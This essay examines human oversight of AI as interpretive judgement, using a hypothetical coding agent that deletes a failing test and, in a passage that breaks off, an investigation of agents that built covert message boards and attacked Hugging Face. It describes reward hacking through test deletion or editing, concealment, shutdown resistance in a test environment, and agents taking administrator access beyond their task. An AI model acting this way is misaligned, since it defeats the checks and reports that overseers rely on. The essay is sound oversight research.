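# Human oversight of AI as interpretive judgement: who should interpret unusual AI behaviour, and what training that takes

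## What it means to interpret AI behaviour

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when she reviews the output of a scan-reading tool, and so does an engineer who reviews a coding agent's changes to a company's software. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) European law requires such oversight for high-risk uses. Much of the work is checking outputs against known right answers. But sometimes the system does something unexpected, and a person has to make an interpretive judgement, which means deciding what the system did, why, and what should follow, with no fixed rule to settle the matter.

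*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate work by people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task to an adequate level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer. Interventions range from correcting one output to halting a process or retraining the system. Oversight works to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe, so a signed form is not evidence that it worked.

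### Three preconditions of monitoring

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, such as an output far from the usual range, a broken rule of the profession, or a mismatch with an outside benchmark. Overseers gather cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. This can fail in three ways. The information may be unavailable because a cue arrives late or is scattered across several systems. The overseer may miss a cue because the screen is cluttered or their attention is waning. Or the overseer may misinterpret the cues when weighing them together to judge how likely and how serious the problem is.

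Gaube and colleagues use the running example of a tool that scans head images for bleeding and gives each a probability score. A radiologist who never sees the score lacks the information. One who scrolls past it has failed to detect the cue. One who sees a high score and attributes it to a blurred image, when the patient is in fact bleeding, has detected the cue but misinterpreted it. Better logs and displays can help a lot with missing information and overlooked cues, but interpretation depends more on the person. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs, experience, biases and the perceived consequences of a mistake among the influences on it, and suggest supporting it with clear standards, training, good records and feedback on past cases.

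### The deleted test

An invented example shows how interpretation differs from error checking. A developer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass. A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as intended. The agent deletes the test and reports that the test suite now passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a real case in which a developer's assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug.

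An error check quickly establishes that the test is gone, the bug remains, and someone should restore the file. A fixed rule can even classify the act. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses such a rule to identify reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Changing, deleting or narrowing a test counts as reward hacking whatever the outcome, while merely reading the test file does not. This rule makes counts consistent, but it doesn't show why the agent deleted the test, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

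The overseer works mainly from the transcript, the stored record of one run of the model. It contains the model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where kept, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before or between actions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent can fix a bug by understanding it or by copying a patch from the project's history, and that the final result looks the same either way. They add that anyone classifying reward hacking needs the agent's full instructions and constraints as well as its actions. In this case, the overseer needs to find out whether anyone had told the agent to leave the tests alone.

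At least four readings fit the bare facts.

The agent may have misread the instruction, taking "make the failing test pass" to mean "get rid of the failure". This is more likely if the wording was vague, no rule covered tests, and the agent's report openly mentioned the deletion. Restoring the file and writing a clearer instruction would easily fix the problem, and running the task again with the clearer wording would test the explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar check on a more alarming behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down in a test environment, but it stopped resisting once the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority. A transcript can also provide evidence against a misreading. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records a run in which a coding agent acknowledged a constraint and then wrote into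 the project's test files anyway.

Or the agent may have learned a shortcut in training. Developers train coding agents on software tasks and reward them when the tests pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that such a reward specifies only part of the objective, so training reinforces tricks that earn the reward as readily as real solutions. Deleting tests is one known trick. Checking this explanation mostly requires evidence from outside the single transcript, such as whether the agent does the same thing across many tasks and wordings, and whether it finds another shortcut when the usual one is blocked. Zhong and colleagues found that making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them, but some agents still wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Whoever deploys the agent can restrict its access to the tests, but only the model's developer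 can fix the reward and retrain the model.

Rerunning the task with a clearer prompt does not cleanly separate these two readings. In one experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the prompt told the models to implement a function according to its specification and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still took a shortcut that violated the specification in more than 85% of tasks. A stricter prompt, which told the models to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and from above 85% to 33% for o3, another OpenAI model. Yet the looser prompt was already fairly clear. So when a behaviour disappears under better wording, the agent may have misunderstood before, or it may have a learned habit that firm wording suppresses. Someone who only rewrites the prompt could leave that habit in place for the next user, who writes a vaguer one.

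A third possibility is that the test was faulty. If it requires a result that contradicts the specification, no honest fix can pass it. Reviewers can check for this by running the test against a solution known to be correct and asking someone who knows the code what the test was for. *ImpossibleBench* consists of tasks deliberately given this defect, for instance by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. On one set, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. With a way to flag the task for a human and stop, its rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These are 2025 models, and the rates will have changed since. The remedy is still clear enough: repair the test, and give the agent a way to report a bad one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern from another benchmark, EvilGenie, where hacking was more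 common in ambiguous tasks with defective checks. A faulty test doesn't excuse the agent, which could have reported the problem and left the file where it was.

The last reading is that the agent deliberately hid what it had done, removing the test and wording its report so that the developer would not find out. An omission in the report is weak evidence of this, since summaries leave things out. Steps that serve only to hide the removal, such as adding an empty test under the old name or altering a log, would be much stronger evidence, as would reasoning text about avoiding notice. This reading calls for the most serious response. The organisation would withdraw the agent's access, preserve the transcripts, review the agent's earlier work and bring in people who can investigate the model itself.

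An overseer has to judge how readily to suspect concealment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that looks for real incidents of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, discusses a case similar to the invented one, in which a coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The deletion could reflect a conflicting objective, poor comprehension or a failure to recall the instruction. The study instructs its automated classifier to assume mundane error when in doubt, but acknowledges that this explanation will become less plausible for some behaviours as models grow more capable. The default seems right for counting incidents, but less obviously right for an overseer who has to decide tonight whether an agent keeps its write access, because wrongly assuming an innocent mistake may do far more harm than a day's interruption.

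A model's chain of thought can help explain its behaviour, but reading it doesn't settle the whole question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the text can contain false assumptions or explicit statements of an undesirable plan, but is not always faithful, meaning that it doesn't always state what produced the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that researchers often assume, without saying so, that this text shows what a model is thinking.

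Ezell and colleagues also give a reason to expect that more than one reading of an incident may be right. In their account, system factors, such as training, and contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a broken tool, lead to what they call cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. For example, a faulty test could trigger a learned shortcut that the agent then leaves out of its report, and the overseer would need more than one remedy. They use "cognitive error" to label observable flaws, without claiming a human-like mental state. "Deliberate" can be used in a similarly limited sense here. The overseer needs to establish that the agent took steps that served to hide the deletion, but does not need to settle questions about its inner life.

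### What makes an overseer effective

A correct interpretation is of little use to an overseer who can't act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects, which an overseer lacks if, for example, the stop button doesn't work. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow through, which an overseer may lose when a task, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues' counter-example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides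 its high rankings of applicants of colour.

In the deleted-test case, a reviewer lacks causal power if she doesn't have permission to undo the agent's changes, and lacks epistemic access if she sees only the message that all tests pass. She may have lost self-control in the relevant sense if she is on the two-hundredth change of a long shift. Her intentions may not fit the role if her bonus depends on shipping by Friday.

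Interpretation falls mainly under epistemic access, but it also needs the other three conditions, since a tired or conflicted reviewer will tend to choose the most convenient reading. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that blames an overseer who lacked one of these is therefore blaming the wrong person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

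Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes the four conditions easier to meet, not as a fifth condition. They hold that training could in principle improve all four, whereas expertise in the task mostly improves epistemic access and only sometimes causal power. This argument is conceptual, and experiments would have to show how much training achieves in practice.

One threat to epistemic access is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine didn't flag. The bias grows as the system becomes more reliable. If the coding agent has fixed its last fifty bugs properly, a reviewer has good reason to attend to something else, and so approves the fifty-first report without noticing the deleted test. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when such inattention has no bad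 consequences for a while.

### Two kinds of overseer

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know the work that the AI is doing, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Interpreting the deleted test takes both kinds of expertise. An engineer who knows the code can tell whether the test was faulty, but she may never have heard that training can reward deleting tests. An oversight expert would recognise that pattern but might not know whether this particular test made sense.

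People who know a subject well do not necessarily have a method for overseeing AI work in it. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, with 41 student answers each, in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as working out where the AI was weak and focusing their checks there. The workshops were small and measured participants' experience rather than their accuracy, so they provide little evidence about which approach catches more errors.

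Reviewers can be compared by their hit rate, the share of bad cases they flag, and their false alarm rate, the share of good cases they wrongly flag. Both rates are needed, because a reviewer who flags every change has a perfect hit rate but is useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which underlies these measures, to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Calculating either rate requires knowing which cases were bad. It is easy to establish that an agent deleted a test, but whether it concealed the deletion on purpose may be the question in dispute.

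### One output or many runs

Oversight often means attending to outputs as they occur. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a 2025 seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, places it "typically at runtime". The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came from the same seminar, is broader. It separates real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, where a developer watches results over days or weeks and retrains or redesigns the system. A further layer covers compliance with regulations and contracts. One person may work in more than one layer, as when the radiologist overrides an output and also reports that the same error keeps coming back.

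The two kinds of work call for different evidence. The engineer who finds the deleted test can restore it immediately, whatever the explanation, and the instructions and the test itself may be enough to reveal a misread instruction or a faulty set-up. Identifying a learned shortcut takes many runs, and identifying concealment usually does too, because a single odd report could be an accident. The number of cases an investigator needs depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the aim is to find rare and harmful acts, such as an agent deleting a database, a few confirmed incidents may be enough, and the main danger is overlooking one. A claim about how often a model cheats needs many more runs, including the uneventful ones.

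Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight will always be feasible when several models or agents interact, because the interaction can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret. They suggest adding guardrails to such systems before deployment.

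## Deciding where a person must have the last word

Somebody's reading of the deleted test has to prevail, since the agent can't both go back to work with a clearer prompt and lose its access. The final interpreter is the person or body whose reading decides what happens next. Laws and company policies commonly assume that this interpreter must be human, and there are at least five arguments for that assumption.

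The arguments support two claims that people often merge. The accuracy claim is that people interpret unusual behaviour better than machines do. The authority claim is that people have the standing to decide what should follow, whoever interprets the behaviour better. A laboratory detects a banned drug far more reliably than a sports tribunal could, yet the tribunal decides whether the athlete may compete. A better model could overturn the accuracy claim next year without affecting the authority claim, though having the authority to decide doesn't ensure that a person decides well.

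### Purposes and answerability

One argument that a person must have the last word is that behaviour counts as a failure only against some purpose or norm, and people set the purposes and norms that AI systems serve. For example, the agent that deleted the test at worst acted too early if the developer's team already planned to retire the test, but it committed a breach if a safety regulator required it. An overseer can't tell which from the transcript alone. Where the existing purposes and norms leave a case open, someone has to extend them, and on this argument only people are entitled to do that.

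Green (2021) is the best-known critic of human oversight, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* gives this argument some support. Green contrasts rules, which fix the consequences in advance, with standards, which leave room for discretion. He says discretion matters most when goals are ambiguous or conflict and cases are hard to classify beforehand. Social workers face both problems when they decide which families to investigate.

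The weakest premise is that only people may extend a norm to an open case. Setting norms and applying them are separate jobs, as with legislatures and courts. A company could write a detailed policy on when agents may remove tests and let a model apply it, and people would still have set the norm. The argument establishes only that people should control the policy and decide the cases its writers failed to foresee or disagreed about. It also doesn't show that the overseer on duty is the right person to decide them. An engineer can say what her team wanted from a test, but she has no special standing to say how much intrusion a benefits claimant should put up with. Green also records the old worry that discretion lets unelected officials treat people arbitrarily.

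A second argument for giving a person authority is that someone must be able to explain a decision that may harm people, face a challenge to it and bear the consequences. A model can't do this, since nobody can fine it, dismiss it or make it apologise sincerely, so a person must make the decision. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ali Shah, who runs responsible-AI work at the consultancy Accenture, said that having somebody accountable is central to the social covenant between people and the businesses they rely on.

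The trouble with this argument is its usually unstated premise that whoever answers for a decision must also have read the case. A hospital answers for its blood analysers although no director looks at the samples, and a company can answer for an automated decision by giving reasons, paying compensation and fixing the system. The argument therefore shows that a named person must be responsible. It supports requiring someone to read the case only where responsibility would otherwise mean little, for instance where a person refused a benefit is owed reasons that fit her circumstances. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate the two requirements. They note that legal purposes sometimes call for human accountability as well as human involvement, and that meaningful oversight doesn't by itself provide accountability.

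### Judgement and calculation

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that judgement differs in kind from calculation. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his 1976 book of the same name, which separates deciding, a computational activity that can be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum argued that we should never let computers make important decisions, even though artificial intelligence may be possible, because such decisions call for qualities that computers will always lack, such as compassion and wisdom. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his thought, also presents his view as one about what computers ought to do. His argument is therefore about authority, and it would apply even to a machine that predicted better than any judge.

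In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Brian Cantwell Smith calls the calculative rationality at which computers excel "reckoning". According to the University of Toronto's account of the 2019 book, he defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and denies that reckoning leads to it. Applied to oversight, the argument would be that interpreting unusual behaviour takes judgement, AI systems only reckon, and people must therefore do the interpreting.

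Smith's premise about machines doesn't depend on how capable they are, because he ties judgement to commitment and responsibility. Agents built since he wrote therefore don't refute it, even though they do many things that people in 2019 would have classed as judgement. But if no performance, however good, could count as judgement, then a system's lack of judgement doesn't predict that it will make more mistakes than a person. Smith's distinction therefore helps us decide who should take responsibility for a reading, but is of little use in predicting whose reading will be right.

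The weakest premise in both versions is that human overseers actually exercise judgement of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls Smith's conception highly idealised and says its implications for when and how to deploy AI are less clear than he suggests. The experts in the timed workshops by Faas and colleagues had no chance to deliberate dispassionately. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, add that people often explain their choices with plausible stories they put together afterwards. They think human explanation works because other people challenge it and check it for consistency over time. They accept that a model's stated reasons are a much less reliable guide to its processing than a person's are to theirs, but suspect that the gap is smaller than it looks. If they are right, some of what passes for individual judgement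 comes from other people's questions, and an overseer whom nobody questions loses that.

### Shared errors and missing categories

The remaining two arguments are about accuracy. Organisations can use one model to read the records of another, but models built from similar data by similar methods may make the same mistakes or may have picked up the same unwanted aims. A model that shares another's faults will overlook them. People don't share these faults, so they should have the last word.

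Suppose a coding agent misreads 10 out of 100 ambiguous instructions, and so does the model that checks it. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread about one of the 100. If the checker misreads the same 10 instructions as the agent, it will catch none of the agent's mistakes. Shared aims could be worse than shared mistakes, because a checker with a reason to protect the agent might approve the most serious cases.

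The doubtful premise is the one about people. Green cites long-standing research on automation bias, which makes reviewers' errors follow those of the system they are checking. A reviewer who reads a model's summary before the transcript can miss whatever the summary left out. The argument also requires only an independent reader, which could be a differently built model or a ten-line program that checks whether the test file still exists. The argument is stronger on aims, because when an organisation doubts whether it can trust any available model, adding another model doesn't remove the doubt. A person is then the sensible default until there is other evidence of trustworthiness.

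The last argument is that automated classifiers sort behaviour into categories their builders chose. Unusual behaviour may fit none of them, in which case the classifier will either miss it or put it in the wrong category, so a person has to decide what it is. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and argue that it needs either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgement about what to allow. Advance limits are enough for a fuel injector pump, because engineers can formally describe the pump and every relevant situation. They can't do this when the context keeps changing or the system's scope of action is open. A coding agent with a command line is much closer to that kind of system than to the pump.

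This reasoning fits a classifier that can only output "reward hacking" or "no reward hacking". It fits a general language model less well, because the model can describe in its own words behaviour that nobody put on a list. The argument's weak premise is therefore that machine readers are limited to fixed categories. Experiments are needed to show how well they handle unfamiliar behaviour.

People can lack the right category too. Manheim and Homewood point out that human reviewers miss failures either because they are fallible or because they don't understand enough to find that type. Further review helps with fallibility but can't supply missing understanding. If three engineers have never heard that training can reward deleting tests, they will probably be no better than one at recognising that failure. The argument for a human reader holds only where that reader knows something about unfamiliar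 behaviour that the classifier's builders did not.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably.

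An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. One reading of the research is that giving people real discretion often makes matters worse. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges using risk scores, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Measures meant to make human input meaningful can also fail. Explanations can raise people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

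Green attributes these findings to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a tool that improves sentencing has to change some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any. He also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm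 for objectivity and precision, then called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In his view, even flawless overseers wouldn't solve the problem, because catching an unjust system's errors makes it harder to argue against having the system at all.

This is a strong case, and a defender of human interpreters should concede much of it. Nobody should assume that an overseer is accurate because she is human and present. But Green criticises only human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. A judge with a risk score has a number to accept or reject, whereas an investigator who spends a day on the full transcript of one incident can look for further evidence. The studies Green cites don't settle whether such investigators do well.

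Some of Green's own evidence is more encouraging. An evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff could override many of its errors. Asking people to commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's can also improve results. Green considers it an open empirical question how effective human oversight can become, though he doubts that training and design could fully fix its flaws.

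He would keep people involved but move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and some uses would be ruled out entirely. It would also have to show through experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, that people can do the oversight it has planned, and it would have to keep monitoring after launch. Before launch, the public or an elected body would review the case and could reject the whole system, which would give them part of the last word. He offers as a model the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

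Johann Laux, who researches the law of oversight at Oxford, also wants overseers to be tested. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he imagined an employer who gives a new overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and considers the instruction requirement met. To find out whether the instructions worked, the employer would have to test her afterwards, which Laux admits is slow and costly. He argued that untested oversight does harm because studies find that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, even though the overseer may be ineffective and the extra trust unwarranted.

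Laux's wider proposal is to build distrust of overseers into institutions, much as democracies do with officials. Agencies would justify each oversight arrangement, rotate their auditors, give some decisions to groups, have separate bodies check one another and let affected people appeal. He acknowledges that rotation can remove auditors just as they become good at the work, and that groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. He also cautions that Green's written justifications may convey too much certainty when people disagree about what outcome is fair. That seems right, and such disagreement also limits what testing can do, because an agency can measure how often overseers spot a wrong diagnosis but can't settle a dispute over values with a test.

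Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, questions the idea of one person overseeing a machine alone. She draws on research in fields from radiology to policing in which expertise arises through people's dealings with one another. If so, oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers and to the people their decisions affect. A system that looks certain may discourage a doctor from asking a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did on average, and users preferred the models that did so. She also wants professionals to help developers curate data and monitor models, because users working alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias.

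On Banks's relational view, a small group with outside contacts makes a better final interpreter than one person. Some of the poor results Green collected may also reflect people working alone with a screen, though that is conjecture. Banks's case for the relational view is more theoretical than experimental.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, in which a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

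In her account of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had the last word. They overrode the automatic safety system and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout, and they concluded that too much water was flowing. A presidential commission found systemic causes but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did misinterpret the situation, but the plant's designers and managers had left them with wrong information.

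Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's set-up disabled the car's own automatic braking. The press quickly focused on the driver. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, adds that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin finds a similar trap for social workers who use predictive tools. They take the blame for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, and for discrimination if they follow the tool and it discriminates.

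This counts against the answerability argument, because an organisation that names a final interpreter may be choosing who will take the blame for things they couldn't control. The remedy is to blame people in proportion to the control they had, and some cases suggest that this is possible. In Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, and newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a widely reported accident, so it helps to preserve the record and not judge the operator until someone has examined it.

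Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. Htin would put legal duties on the organisations. Deployers would have to design the human role around what people can do, and train staff on how the system fails. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show they had followed a recognised risk-management process. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures. European law covers only part of this. It requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

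### More activity than anyone can read

Even a capable overseer with real control has limited time to read. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and that reading one carefully takes five minutes. Reading them all would take about 833 hours, a full day's work for more than a hundred reviewers. If an automated filter passes on 1% of the runs, one reviewer can just about read those, but the filter's decision on the other 9,900 is final because no person reviews them.

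Manheim and Homewood observe that some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. They also observe that live oversight isn't meaningful when language models change code, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. Tests can partly replace live oversight. The deleted test is therefore more serious than it first appears, because the agent removed a check people rely on when they can't follow its changes. Manheim and Homewood also warn against the usual bad solution of having a person approve decisions that the computer has in effect already made.

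The volume of AI activity rules out having a person interpret everything, but it weakens human authority less, because people can exercise that authority by setting limits in advance. Aviation works partly this way, since crews may use automatic flight guidance only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. For AI agents, people would decide which actions to block, what the filter should flag and how many misses to tolerate. Whoever sets the filter's threshold is making a decision about oversight, even if it looks like a technical setting, and should be accountable for it. Someone also has to read a random sample of the runs the filter let through to find out what it misses.

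### Choosing the cases

People can't read everything, so an organisation has to choose which cases a person reads. Green offers a grid for deciding an algorithm's role in a type of government decision. The role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy rigorous testing has shown the algorithm to be, relative to the stakes.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
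|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm involved where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm involved where research shows a benefit |

The grid sorts kinds of decision before anyone deploys a system. Sorting individual incidents afterwards takes finer criteria, and the arguments above suggest four.

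The novelty criterion comes from the argument about missing categories. Behaviour is novel if the organisation has not already interpreted it in this setting. The hundredth deleted test with the same known cause can go to a standard remedy, but a deletion followed by an altered log needs a person if nobody has seen that before. An automated filter is likely to be least reliable on new behaviour, which is another reason to sample the unflagged runs.

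Severity is the harm that would follow if the reading were wrong. It depends more on the setting than on the act. Deleting a test from an infusion pump's software could kill a patient, whereas the same deletion in a hobby project wastes an evening. Overseers should count the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did, and multiply a small harm by the number of people it affects.

Reversibility matters for both the agent's act and the organisation's response. An engineer can restore a file from the project's history in a minute, but nobody can fully undo a leaked medical record or a wrongful arrest. Before any act that risks such harm, the agent has to stop and wait for a person to interpret the situation. Suspending an agent's access is usually easy to undo, so a simple rule can do it overnight and a person can interpret the behaviour in the morning. Restoring full access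 is riskier, so a person should make that decision. Suspension can still do harm, though, if a hospital ward depends on the agent.

When norms are contested, a person should interpret the behaviour, even if a machine could read the record perfectly. Norms are contested when informed people agree on the facts but still disagree about whether the behaviour was wrong. For example, a benefits agent may have followed its instructions exactly when it searched claimants' public social media posts for undeclared income. An oversight expert can establish that it did so, but has no special authority to decide whether it should have. A body with a mandate should make that decision, and Banks's account gives a reason to include claimants in that body. Once the body has decided, a model can apply the policy to later cases of the same kind, subject to appeal.

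Some criteria matter more than others. Serious or irreversible harm is enough to justify a human reading, even when the behaviour is familiar. A novel but trivial oddity can wait in a queue. Where a norm is contested and the stakes are low, one considered policy decision is better than many separate readings. Any case sent to a person needs someone who can interpret it and act. If the organisation can't provide such a person, it should keep the agent away from that work, because naming someone who can't do the job will only create another crumple zone.

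## Assembling and reading the record of an incident

Whoever makes the final judgement on a case needs a record to interpret. For the deleted test, one transcript and the project's file history may be enough. When hundreds of agents act together for days, the record is too long for anyone to read in full, some of it may be missing or false, and the company that holds it has a stake in the outcome.

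In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three researchers could establish about the attack during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

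OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a software store they all used, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

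### Fixing the questions

With this much material, a reader who starts without a question can find an anecdote to support almost any story. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only for testing, or never intended for release?
2. What prompts and instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
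4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one, and it turned out to be a good question. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for a way around it.

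The agreement didn't cover whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. As with the deleted test, the remedy depends on the cause, so someone with full answers to all seven questions still couldn't tell whether OpenAI needed to retrain the model or just repair the benchmark.

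OpenAI also set the period studied, from 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to the software store, to 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits make sense for a study of one attack, but agents had been setting up unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

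### Securing the records

The investigators worked mainly from two records. The first was a copy of the message board, which held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After grouping the fragments, the investigators counted over 70,000 messages and files, so the raw number of entries would have exaggerated the traffic about seventeenfold. The second record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, all with their chains of thought.

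Some evidence was lost before anyone asked for it. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh one. OpenAI says this erased the messages on a previous board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Replacing a compromised system is sensible, but someone should copy the old one first.

OpenAI copied the main board on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI has since said that by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system that held the board, which probably made it possible for them to edit or delete messages. The investigators think the agents probably didn't alter much, because they saw no deletion succeed and the agents had little reason to delete anything. A copy taken on 13 July would have removed most of the doubt about whether messages were changed.

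The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. Without times, nobody can tell whether an agent joined the attack because of a message or had started before reading it. The investigators searched for moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance in a web server's reply, and assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Because known times tend to cluster, the test is a poor guide to accuracy over long stretches without any. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

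### Estimating what is missing

An incomplete set of transcripts can look complete because nothing in it shows what is missing. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search finds the dramatic runs but can miss agents whose part in the attack was less obvious.

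An investigator can measure the gap by drawing messages at random from the board and looking for each one in the transcripts. Every message had an author, and that author's transcript should contain the action that posted it.

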